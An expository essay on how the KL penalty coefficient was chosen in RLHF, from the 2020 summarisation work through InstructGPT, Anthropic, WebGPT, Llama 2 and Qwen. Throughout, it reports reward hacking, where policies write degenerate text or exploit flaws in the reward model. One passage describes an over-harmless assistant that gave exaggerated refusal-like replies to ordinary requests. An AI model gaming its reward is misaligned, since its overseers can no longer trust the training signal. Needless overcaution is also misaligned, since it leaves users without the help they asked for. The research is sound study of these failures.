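"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes samples from the far end of the curve, where the KL from the supervised model is about 250 nats. For a post complaining about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Other summaries contained the same misspellings, swearing, claims that something was "negatively effecting" the writer's life, and closing pleas such as "pls halp". The summaries were long and bad, but they still gave the rough gist of the post. Over 48 tokens, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, so each token is about 180 times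 as probable under the policy as under the supervised model, in the geometric mean.

Two of these habits resemble biases that the researchers measured in their final reward models, one towards length and the other towards requests for advice. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not ask for advice, the 1.3B reward model usually scored a human-written summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end. The connection is a guess, because the 250-nat policy had trained against an earlier version of the reward model. A bias towards requests for advice would fit the training data, though, since about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and people often want advice about those.

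The published table doesn't include this policy's coefficient. Extending the inverse-square rule from the rm3 runs gives about 0.014, but the rule is based on only three runs between 4 and 19 nats and may not hold at 250 nats.

At 14 nats, by contrast, the reward model seems to have remained useful. The final 6.7B reward model picked the same summary as a labeller in 70% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model and 62% of pairs from the trained 6.7B policy. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the trained policy's summaries were probably just harder to tell apart.

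By then, the supervised model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality. Given two summaries from the trained policy, labellers preferred the one that was more probable under the 6.7B supervised model only 47% of the time. Making a summary more typical of the reference was no longer an improvement in itself, but the penalty could still keep the policy where the reward model's scores were reliable.

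Those scores had become reliable farther from the supervised model. Between rm3 and rm4, the final reward model, the researchers added about 17,600 comparisons, roughly 12,000 of which included a summary from one of the three PPO policies trained against rm3. Those policies were 4, 9 and 19 nats from the supervised model, so rm4's training data already covered the 18 nats that its own 1.3B policy reached. That distance might be too far for a reward model trained only on samples from a supervised model.

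### The later life of 0.05

Stiennon and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.05. They report in their appendix that both main runs used it, and in the same paragraph they attribute the learning rates to a little experimentation and rough extrapolation from model size. The table suggests that they chose β similarly, since they had tried 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 with the previous reward model and used the lowest for the final runs. They also had human judgements of policies trained against that reward model with different coefficients, which may have guided the choice.

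Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the TL;DR pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They closely followed the 2020 PPO settings except for the learning rate, and kept β at 0.05. They also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparison pairs without a separate reward model. DPO has its own β, which they also set to 0.05 to match PPO. The paper reports no tests of other values.

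This worked well with the larger models. GPT-3.5, as the judge, chose the best 6.9B policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1B runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and the judge chose their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to write whole sentences without spaces between the words.

Throughout these two runs, the penalty at β = 0.05 subtracted 2.5 points from the reward at 50 nats and 4.25 points at 85. Both runs still reached a higher penalised reward than the others, because the optimiser had found text that the reward model scored highly enough to outweigh the penalty. Huang and colleagues also found that the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, worse than chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed on 73% and 77%. The same coefficient was adequate with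 a good reward model but gave little protection with a poor one.

Even among the sounder reward models, the effective strength of a 0.05 penalty varied, because Huang and colleagues copied the 2020 normalisation, which does not change the spread of the scores. On the validation data, scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8B reward models and 1.91 for the 6.9B ones. If the scores for summaries of a single post differ in the same proportion, then by the inverse-square formula the optimal 6.9B policy would be about twice as far from its reference as the 2.8B one at the same β.

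*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports divergences for several training methods on the same task. The paper proposes an algorithm that fits the policy to differences in reward between pairs of responses, and compares it with PPO and DPO on Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

| Model | Method | KL from supervised model (nats) | Preferred to human-written summary |
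|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 29.6 | 42.7% |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 29.7 | 47.2% |
| 1.4B | PPO | 29.3 | 51.7% |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 32.6 | 55.1% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 64.3 | 53.7% |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 28.1 | 63.1% |
| 2.8B | PPO | 27.2 | 67.4% |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 29.0 | 70.2% |

Unlike DPO, iterative DPO trains on fresh pairs from the current policy, ranked by the reward model. PPO's divergence was about 50% higher than in the 1.3B runs of 2020. The divergence had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 nats across three random seeds, so the wide scatter among Huang and colleagues' 1B runs is not typical of the task.

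Neither KL divergence nor average reward was enough to predict how good the summaries would be. At 1.4 billion parameters, PPO and the two forms of DPO ended with divergences within half a nat of each other, but their success rates ranged from 43% to 52%. At 2.8 billion, DPO and PPO had almost the same average reward (2.40 and 2.37), but DPO's divergence was more than twice as large, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries 14 percentage points less often.

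## Assistant models in 2022: coefficients from 0.02 down to 0.001

In 2022, developers moved from single tasks such as summarisation to assistants that respond to almost any written request, and used smaller coefficients. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with β = 0.02, less than half the 0.05 of its 2020 summarisation project. Anthropic trained its assistant with β = 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. All three projects used reward scores that estimate the log-odds of a human preference, so the fall reflects more than a change of units.

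### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, mostly on requests customers had sent to OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' responses. One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the responses of all three models.

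| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| β | 0.02 |
| Reference policy | supervised model (two epochs on the example answers) |
| Episodes | 256,000 |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Distinct prompts | about 31,000 |
| Longest response | 1,000 tokens |
| Pretraining coefficient | 27.8 |

An episode is one response to one prompt, so the run consisted of 500 batches and used each prompt about eight times. Rewards were undiscounted, as in 2020.

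At β = 0.02, each nat of divergence lowers the reward by 0.02 in log-odds, the difference between a 50% and a 50.5% chance of winning a comparison. Lowering the reward by 1 takes 50 nats, compared with 20 at β = 0.05. But assistants write longer responses than summarisers, and the penalty applies to the sum over all tokens. A drift of 0.3 nats per token, about what the final 2020 policies had, comes to 14.4 nats in a 48-token summary, for a penalty of 0.72 at β = 0.05. In a 200-token answer it comes to 60 nats, for which the penalty would be 3 at β = 0.05 and is 1.2 at β = 0.02. The lower coefficient therefore offset part of the effect of the extra length, although Ouyang and colleagues do not give this as their reason.

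Unlike the 2020 paper, theirs reports no final KL divergence for any model.

### How OpenAI chose 0.02

This coefficient, unlike most published ones, is supported by human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and asked labellers to rate the responses from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. All of these policies also had the pretraining term described below, so that term did not make the KL penalty redundant.

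The result at β = 2 was bad because the penalty was too strong. Each nat of KL divergence subtracts 2 points from the reward, so moving one nat from the reference is worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by at least 2 points, which corresponds to a predicted 88% preference rate for the new responses over the old ones. If scores had a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy would be just 0.125 nats from the reference, making it practically the same as the supervised model.

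The bad result at β = 0 is harder to interpret. The penalty may improve training, or the unpenalised policy may only have gone too far by the end of the run and would have been fine if the researchers had stopped it sooner. Ratings and divergence measured at several points in each run would distinguish the two explanations, but the published sweep includes only the ratings for each coefficient.

### The pretraining term

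PPO training made the models worse at some standard language benchmarks, including SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term to the objective:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) + γ · E[ ln π(z) ]

Here z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ is 27.8. The term rewards the policy for continuing to give ordinary text a high probability. Training used eight pretraining examples for every episode, which doubled the training time. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this term.

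The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO, no pretraining term | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The simpler remedy of raising β to keep the policy closer to the reference did not fully reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The researchers set γ to 0, used the original GPT-3 as the reference and raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reward fell sharply at the highest values. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results. By contrast, a γ of 20 or more reversed both losses in the same model with little drop in reward, and 27.8 worked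 well at all three sizes.

Part of the explanation is probably that training measures the divergence on the policy's own responses to customers' prompts, so the penalty does little to constrain how the policy treats a DROP passage. The direction of the divergence also matters. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, the average of ln π(z) over D equals −KL(D ‖ π) plus a constant, so the pretraining term is itself a KL penalty, with the policy as the second argument. KL(π ‖ ρ) penalizes the policy only lightly when it stops producing some of the reference's text, whereas KL(D ‖ π) penalizes it heavily when any kind of text in the data becomes improbable under it.

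Training length still had to be limited even with the pretraining term. When the researchers doubled it to 512,000 episodes, the 1.3-billion-parameter model began with better scores than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP but ended slightly below it. They also found no benefit from training that model beyond 256,000 episodes. At least three settings therefore restrained the final InstructGPT models: the KL coefficient, the pretraining coefficient and a fixed number of episodes.

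### Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their reference policy was a pretrained model trained to behave, without a prompt, as it would with a prompt designed to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They did not fine-tune on human-written answers. In most runs, they limited responses to 128 tokens.

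"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 after a scan of various hyperparameters. The paper says the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training, because the divergence was typically below 100 nats, and might be "wholly unnecessary".

The arithmetic supports them. A divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The reward model's scores convert to preferences by the formula

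P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or 52.5%. In Elo points, the chess rating scale that the paper also uses, it is about 17. A policy that drifts by 100 nats comes out ahead as long as the reward model expects its responses to win slightly more than half the time. The next table compares this with OpenAI's coefficients.

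| β | Penalty for 100 nats | Win probability needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

A divergence of 100 nats is large for responses of this length. Over 128 tokens, it averages 0.78 nats per token, two to three times the per-token drift of the final 2020 policies. But "below 100" is only an upper limit, and Bai and colleagues do not give a typical value.

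Despite these figures and the lack of a pretraining term, Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most benchmarks when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. The smaller models lost accuracy. Both papers tested on HellaSwag, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the whole difference from OpenAI's results. The projects also differed in starting models, data and response length, and neither paper tests which of these mattered. Anthropic's result does show that a near-zero β doesn't by itself cause the losses that OpenAI reported.

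### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence during training and found an approximately straight line through much of each run. Quadrupling the divergence from 4 to 16 nats, for example, would double the gain in reward.

Their explanation treats the trained policy as a small change to the reference. Suppose that

π(y) = ρ(y) · (1 + ε · h(y))

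where h describes which responses become more or less probable, and ε is the size of the change. The function h must average zero under the reference so that the probabilities still sum to 1. To leading order,

gain in reward = ε · E[ h · r ]

KL(π ‖ ρ) = ½ · ε² · E[ h² ]

with both averages taken over the reference's responses. Doubling ε doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence, so the gain is proportional to √KL. The divergence has no term in ε alone because it is at its minimum, zero, when the two policies are equal. The reward does have one because the reference was not previously trained for this reward, and so has no reason to sit at a maximum.

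Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF training stays within the range where this approximation holds. But a straight line can also appear when the change is large. If the reference's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal policy gains s²/β in reward at a divergence of s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain = s · √(2 · KL)

which is exact at any distance. The line is therefore consistent with their explanation but does not establish it. At 30 nats, a typical response from the policy is also about 10 trillion times as probable as it was under the reference, hardly a small change to a whole response. The approximation is more plausible for individual tokens: 30 nats over 128 tokens is 0.23 nats each, which makes each token about 1.26 times as probable.

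The same formula lends some support to one of their guesses, that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given divergence. The guess holds when scores are normally distributed, because the optimal policy has the highest reward possible at its divergence. They also suggested that, because the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel, a developer could measure the slope with a small model and predict how much a larger one would gain.

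### What held the drift back

At β = 0.001, with a reward standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy would be 500,000 nats from the reference. Anthropic's runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so something other than the penalty must have limited the divergence.

Several of Bai and colleagues' settings may have limited divergence, though they did not test them separately. The learning rate was a hundredth of the one they used in pretraining, and in later runs they halved it every 100,000 samples. PPO's clipping kept each update small, and the token limit left less text over which divergence could accumulate. The runs were also finite, and some ended early because training had become unstable.

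None of these settings limits the total divergence. A developer who copies β = 0.001 but trains for longer, at a higher learning rate or on longer responses could end up much further from the reference model.

Overoptimization can also occur at low divergence. To look for it, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them, with responses of at most 32 tokens. The two models' scores agreed on the policy's progress for roughly the first 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which meant that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The test probably understates the problem because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two models may share some errors. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization.

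An earlier version of the assistant had been trained too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. It gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the middle. No single β could have corrected this, because a higher one would have held back helpfulness too. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

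They dealt with overoptimization mainly by collecting new data. About once a week, they used their best policies to collect fresh comparisons, trained new reward models on the enlarged dataset and then trained new policies. OpenAI had done something similar in 2020 when it added comparisons of PPO summaries to its final reward model's training data. Weekly collection extends the reward model's training data to the responses that the policy now gives, while a KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses already covered by that data.

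Even then, the reward model overestimated how much people would prefer the later policies. Much of the gap arose because the policy wrote only one reply during training, at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but wrote replies throughout the conversation in the human tests. A KL divergence measured on single replies to fixed prompts does not include this effect.

### Testing the penalty against a known standard

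In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes with KL divergence. Human ratings would have been too expensive for the many points they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

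The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-N sampling. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. In PPO, β was 0 except in the experiments on the KL penalty itself, so most runs had no explicit limit on total divergence.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

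best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

R is the improvement over the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each set of runs. (In the paper they are α and β, but that β is not the KL coefficient.) Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at the start, and b measures how strongly overoptimization counteracts that improvement. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at zero divergence, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small divergences.

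The best-of-N formula, chosen from data with N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with N up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. The best divergence for PPO is therefore exp(2a/b − 2) nats, which is very sensitive to the reward model. Raising a/b from 3 to 3.3 would move the peak from 55 to 99 nats. In the PPO experiments, a was nearly the same for all proxy reward models, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A policy can therefore go further from the reference when the reward model is larger, and a target KL that is right for one reward model may be badly wrong for another.

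The formulas also show how much a wrong target reduces the improvement. The table gives the share of the maximum improvement that remains at various divergences. These shares are the same for all values of a and b.

| Divergence relative to the peak | PPO | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

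With PPO, training to half or double the best KL divergence loses less than a tenth of the improvement. This may be why labellers rated InstructGPT policies about equally well at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. For larger errors, overshooting the best divergence is worse than undershooting it, so a lower divergence is safer when the best value is unknown.

The evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to results from methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the divergence, but about as well as a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula. More preference data gave better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward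 optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for how the peak depends on the amount of data.

The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Within this setup, a target KL found with the smaller policy would have suited the larger one, provided the reward model stayed the same.

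The researchers also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model along the way, as Anthropic did. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the total improvement is k times the improvement for a distance of d/k:

R = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

The additional improvement is b · d · ln k. Under these assumptions, the peak occurs at k times the original d, so k = 2 quadruples the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this cannot continue for ever-larger k, and they did not test the prediction.

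### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion parameters with several values of β, against a proxy of the same size. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point, whether or not there was a penalty. Higher coefficients worked like early stopping, because they made the divergence level off and the gold score settle earlier, at a point that the unpenalised run had also passed through.

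At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, probably because the penalty discourages changes that increase divergence without raising the reward. But only the proxy score improved. A developer who compared runs by proxy score and KL alone would conclude that the penalty had helped. The penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the researchers set β to 0 in all their other PPO experiments.

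This finding appears to conflict with the InstructGPT sweep, in which labellers gave poor ratings to a policy trained with β = 0. Both results could hold if the InstructGPT runs all lasted the standard 256,000 episodes. By the end, the unpenalised policy would have passed its peak, while policies with β near 0.01 or 0.02 would have settled close to theirs. The best β would then depend on the length of the run, and a lower coefficient would have looked better in a shorter run. But the projects also differed in other ways that could matter, including the pretraining term and the use of real human raters.

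Gao and colleagues thought the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. All their experiments, with or without a KL penalty, also used PPO, which restrains each update and so slows the growth of the total divergence. A less restrained algorithm might need the penalty more. Gao and colleagues could not explain why PPO's indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

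Another limitation is that the gold model has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their weaknesses. If so, the experiments would miss errors that human judges would catch. The gold model also cannot show where human labels differ from what people really want.

Even if a penalty and early stopping produce equally good policies, they differ in convenience. Early stopping requires knowing when to stop, and the proxy score can't show this because it keeps rising. The experiments used the gold score to find the right moment, but a real project needs repeated human ratings during the run or a divergence limit borrowed from earlier work. With a penalty, the run settles by itself, but choosing the coefficient also takes human ratings, as it did in OpenAI's sweep.

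### WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI had already combined a penalty with early stopping. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what they found. The reference was a model trained to imitate people doing the same task, and β was 0.02. They stopped the runs at these divergences:

| Policy size | Divergence at the end (nats per episode) | Penalty at β = 0.02 |
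|---|---|---|
| 760M | 10.5 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 6.8 | 0.14 |
| 175B | about 12 | about 0.24 |

These KLs are summed over whole episodes, each of which can contain dozens of search and browsing commands and a paragraph-length answer. So although the totals are similar to those for the 2020 summaries, the drift per token was much lower.

People preferred the 175-billion-parameter policy's answers to those of its reference 58% of the time, a gain of 0.32 in log-odds. The penalty was 0.24, not much smaller than the gain, so the same coefficient of 0.02 was no longer negligible for this policy.

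Best-of-64 sampling from the reference did better. People preferred its answers 68% of the time, at a divergence of only 3.2 nats. Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling benefits from many attempts, particularly on the web, where the model can visit more sites and judge afterwards which were useful. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-N brought no significant benefit, so they left it out of the final WebGPT models, which were therefore unaffected by the coefficient and the stopping points. Those models used the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on model size, which corresponds to divergences of 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2 nats.

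DeepMind's GopherCite, which also answers questions with quotations from web pages, had an adjustable penalty in a different form. As described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), the training loss was a weighted average:

loss = w · KL penalty + (1 − w) · reinforcement learning loss

Dividing by 1 − w shows that w/(1 − w) is equivalent to β. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and a weight of 0.1 to β = 0.11, so w cannot be compared directly with the other coefficients. The researchers used decreasing values of w, accepting less diverse answers in exchange for a higher expected reward. They trained with advantage actor-critic, an older method than PPO, and used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response.

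They also protected diversity before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the supervised model for only 60 steps, to keep it as close as possible to the pretrained model. The KL coefficient doesn't reflect this restraint, because the penalty measures divergence from the supervised model.

Raters checked whether answers were plausible and supported by the quotation. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, reinforcement learning raised the share of good first answers from 50% to 61%. But when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the supervised model reached 80% and the RL-trained policy only 75%, possibly because the policy's answers had become less diverse and gave the reward model less to choose from. That difference is within the margin of error, and on questions that called for longer explanations the order was reversed, with 67% for the RL-trained policy (best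 of 16) and 58% for the supervised model (best of 64).

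## Llama 2 and open PPO recipes, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, several teams published their PPO settings together with open models or code. The KL penalty coefficients they chose vary fortyfold, from 0.005 to 0.2, although all the teams trained assistants by broadly the same method. Part of this variation comes from differences in the reward model, the scale of its scores and the choice of reference model.

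### Two coefficients for four model sizes

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2-Chat assistants with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.01 for the 7 and 13 billion parameter models and 0.005 for the 34 and 70 billion parameter models.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| β, 7B and 13B | 0.01 |
| β, 34B and 70B | 0.005 |
| Reward | whitened |
| Responses per iteration | 512 |
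| Iterations | 200 to 400 |
| PPO clipping | 20% |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, constant |
| Early stopping | evaluations on held-out prompts |

A Llama 2 PPO run used between 102,400 and 204,800 responses, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so its longest runs would have lasted about a day and a half.

The reward came from two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers and for any response that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for everything else. Touvron and colleagues converted the chosen score to log-odds and then whitened it, which they found important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

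Because the reward scores are whitened, β here sets the KL penalty in standard deviations of reward per nat. A divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by one standard deviation at β = 0.01 and by half of one at β = 0.005. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 applied to scores in log-odds, so it can't be compared directly with these values.

Both penalties are weak. For normally distributed scores, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2β²), which gives 5,000 nats at β = 0.01 and 20,000 nats at β = 0.005. A few hundred iterations at a small learning rate will not move the policy nearly that far. The length of the run probably limited the drift more than the penalty did, as in Anthropic's 2022 work. The use of early stopping also suggests this, because when the run ended would have mattered little if the penalty had already stopped the drift.

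Gao and colleagues' experiments imply that the training reward cannot show when to stop, even on new prompts. Touvron and colleagues had a partial safeguard, a second, more general reward model trained on open preference datasets. They had not yet seen its scores diverge from human preferences, and suspected that frequent model updates were helping. Their account of PPO does not specify which evaluations they used to decide when to end a run.

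The Llama 2 paper does not give a reason for halving β in the larger models, results for any other value, or a measured divergence. Earlier work suggests two possible reasons. In the 2020 summarisation project, the 6.7B policy ended 4 nats closer to its starting model than the 1.3B policy with the same β, so a large policy may need a lower coefficient to diverge as much. The larger Llama models may also have trained against better reward models, which allow more divergence before true quality falls. It is less likely that large policies can safely diverge further just because of their size. When Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same divergence.

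### The drift that came before PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat models, RLHF-V1 to V5, collecting new human comparisons and training new reward models along the way. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the current model writes K answers to each prompt and the developers fine-tune a model on the answers the reward model scores highest. After that, Meta added PPO as a last stage, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

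Rejection sampling has no β, but it still moves the policy, and the best-of-N formula gives a rough estimate of how far. If fine-tuning exactly reproduced the best of 10 samples, the new model would be 1.4 nats from the old one. Repeating the step with the same reward model would be equivalent to taking the best of 100 samples from the original model, at 3.6 nats. Four rounds would be equivalent to taking the best of 10,000, at 8.2 nats. Each round after the first adds more than 1.4 nats to the total because it moves the policy in the same direction as the earlier rounds.

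The best-of-N formula only approximates Meta's process, because the reward model changed between rounds, the researchers sometimes sampled at temperatures above 1, and fine-tuning does not reproduce its target exactly. The formula does not apply to the 7B, 13B and 34B models. Only the 70B model generated samples, and the smaller models learned from its best answers, so the formula does not limit how far they moved from their own supervised versions. This difference in training does not explain the two values of β, because the 34B model learned from the 70B model's answers and still shared its coefficient.

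The early rounds also caused some loss of ability, which people often expect a KL penalty to prevent. RLHF-V3, trained only on samples from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues then added the best samples from all previous rounds to the training data. They report considerable improvement but give no figures.

Touvron and colleagues define PPO's penalty as divergence from "the original policy" but do not identify that policy further, so the reference model is not entirely clear. In one sentence they describe PPO as optimising "the pretrained language model", following the 2020 summarisation work, although the reference there was a supervised model. They also state that PPO started from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. The original policy is most naturally read as this checkpoint, frozen when PPO began. On that reading, the divergence starts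 at zero and the penalty does not count changes made by rejection sampling.

The ambiguity about the reference model has little effect on the strength of the penalty. If the reference was the supervised model and the checkpoint was already 8.2 nats away from it, the extra penalty would be 0.08 standard deviations at β = 0.01 and 0.04 at β = 0.005. Even at 30 nats, it would be only 0.3 and 0.15. The ambiguity would matter much more for a divergence figure. A report that "PPO moved the policy 10 nats" could describe the total change from the supervised model or only the change since the checkpoint.

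### Resetting the reference

Some pipelines that run several rounds of PPO go further and make the final model of each round the reference for the next. This loosens the penalty even if β never changes. After one round at the optimum, the policy is

π₁(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

With π₁ as the new reference and the same reward, the next optimum is

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp( 2 · r(x, y) / β )

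Running k rounds at a coefficient β has the same optimum as a single round at β/k. For example, three rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one at about 0.033. If the reward model changes between rounds, the exponent in the optimal policy contains the sum of the different rewards instead of k times a single reward.

Measuring the total drift requires comparing the policy with the first reference. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.5, each round ends 2 nats from its own reference. After three rounds the logged values are 2, 2 and 2, but the final policy is 18 nats from the original model.

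Resetting the reference model each round still makes sense if developers collect fresh comparisons from each round's policy, as Anthropic did. The new reward model is then most reliable near that policy, not near the original supervised model. A penalty measured against the original would keep the policy in a region that the newer comparisons no longer cover. With resets, however, the objective does not limit total drift, which depends on the number of rounds as well as the penalty coefficient.

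### Recipes at 0.04 and 0.05

Other teams used coefficients several times higher than Meta's. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes Alibaba's first Qwen models, gives a β of 0.04 for PPO. The team sampled two responses for each prompt and normalised the reward using its running mean. Subtracting a mean doesn't change the optimal policy, so unless the team also divided by the standard deviation, the effect of this penalty depends on the spread of the reward model's scores.

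The Qwen team found that, with their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to prevent losses on benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension, though not on those strictly about code or mathematics. In OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model, by contrast, even a much higher β did not fully undo the losses on reading comprehension. The Qwen team reported no figures for their finding and tied it to one particular reward model, so it shows at most that the losses are not inevitable. They also tried a pretraining term like OpenAI's, which needed far more pretraining text than PPO data to work. Too large a coefficient held back learning from the reward model, and too small a one barely helped.

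*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) disagrees with Anthropic about whether the penalty matters. Its 7B models, built on a version of Meta's first LLaMA with additional Chinese pretraining, were trained to be helpful and harmless. With plain PPO, the reward climbed and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had collapsed into a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Its responses grew longer and more predictable, and its divergence from the reference model rose.

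The researchers then tested one constraint at a time. Normalising the reward and clipping it to a narrow range kept training stable for a while, but the divergence and the other warning signs kept rising. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. The entropy bonus was fragile, since changing one of its thresholds by 10% made training fail. For the KL penalty, they used β = 0.05 and noted that Anthropic had seen little effect at 0.001. They concluded that the penalty is critical for long runs.

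The two results are compatible. Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001 is fifty times weaker than 0.05, so its results don't show what the stronger penalty would have done. Anthropic's largest policies were also seven times the size of those in the Chinese experiments, and it kept retraining its reward models. The Chinese experiments used a fixed reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons, which a policy can over-optimize sooner.

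The researchers describe the KL divergence at β = 0.05 as almost zero, even though response quality had improved a great deal. At the same β, the 2020 summarisation policies had diverged by 14 to 19 nats. Whether the divergence is almost zero may depend on the unit. The penalty applies to each token, and an average of 0.05 nats per token would look close to zero on most plots but adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

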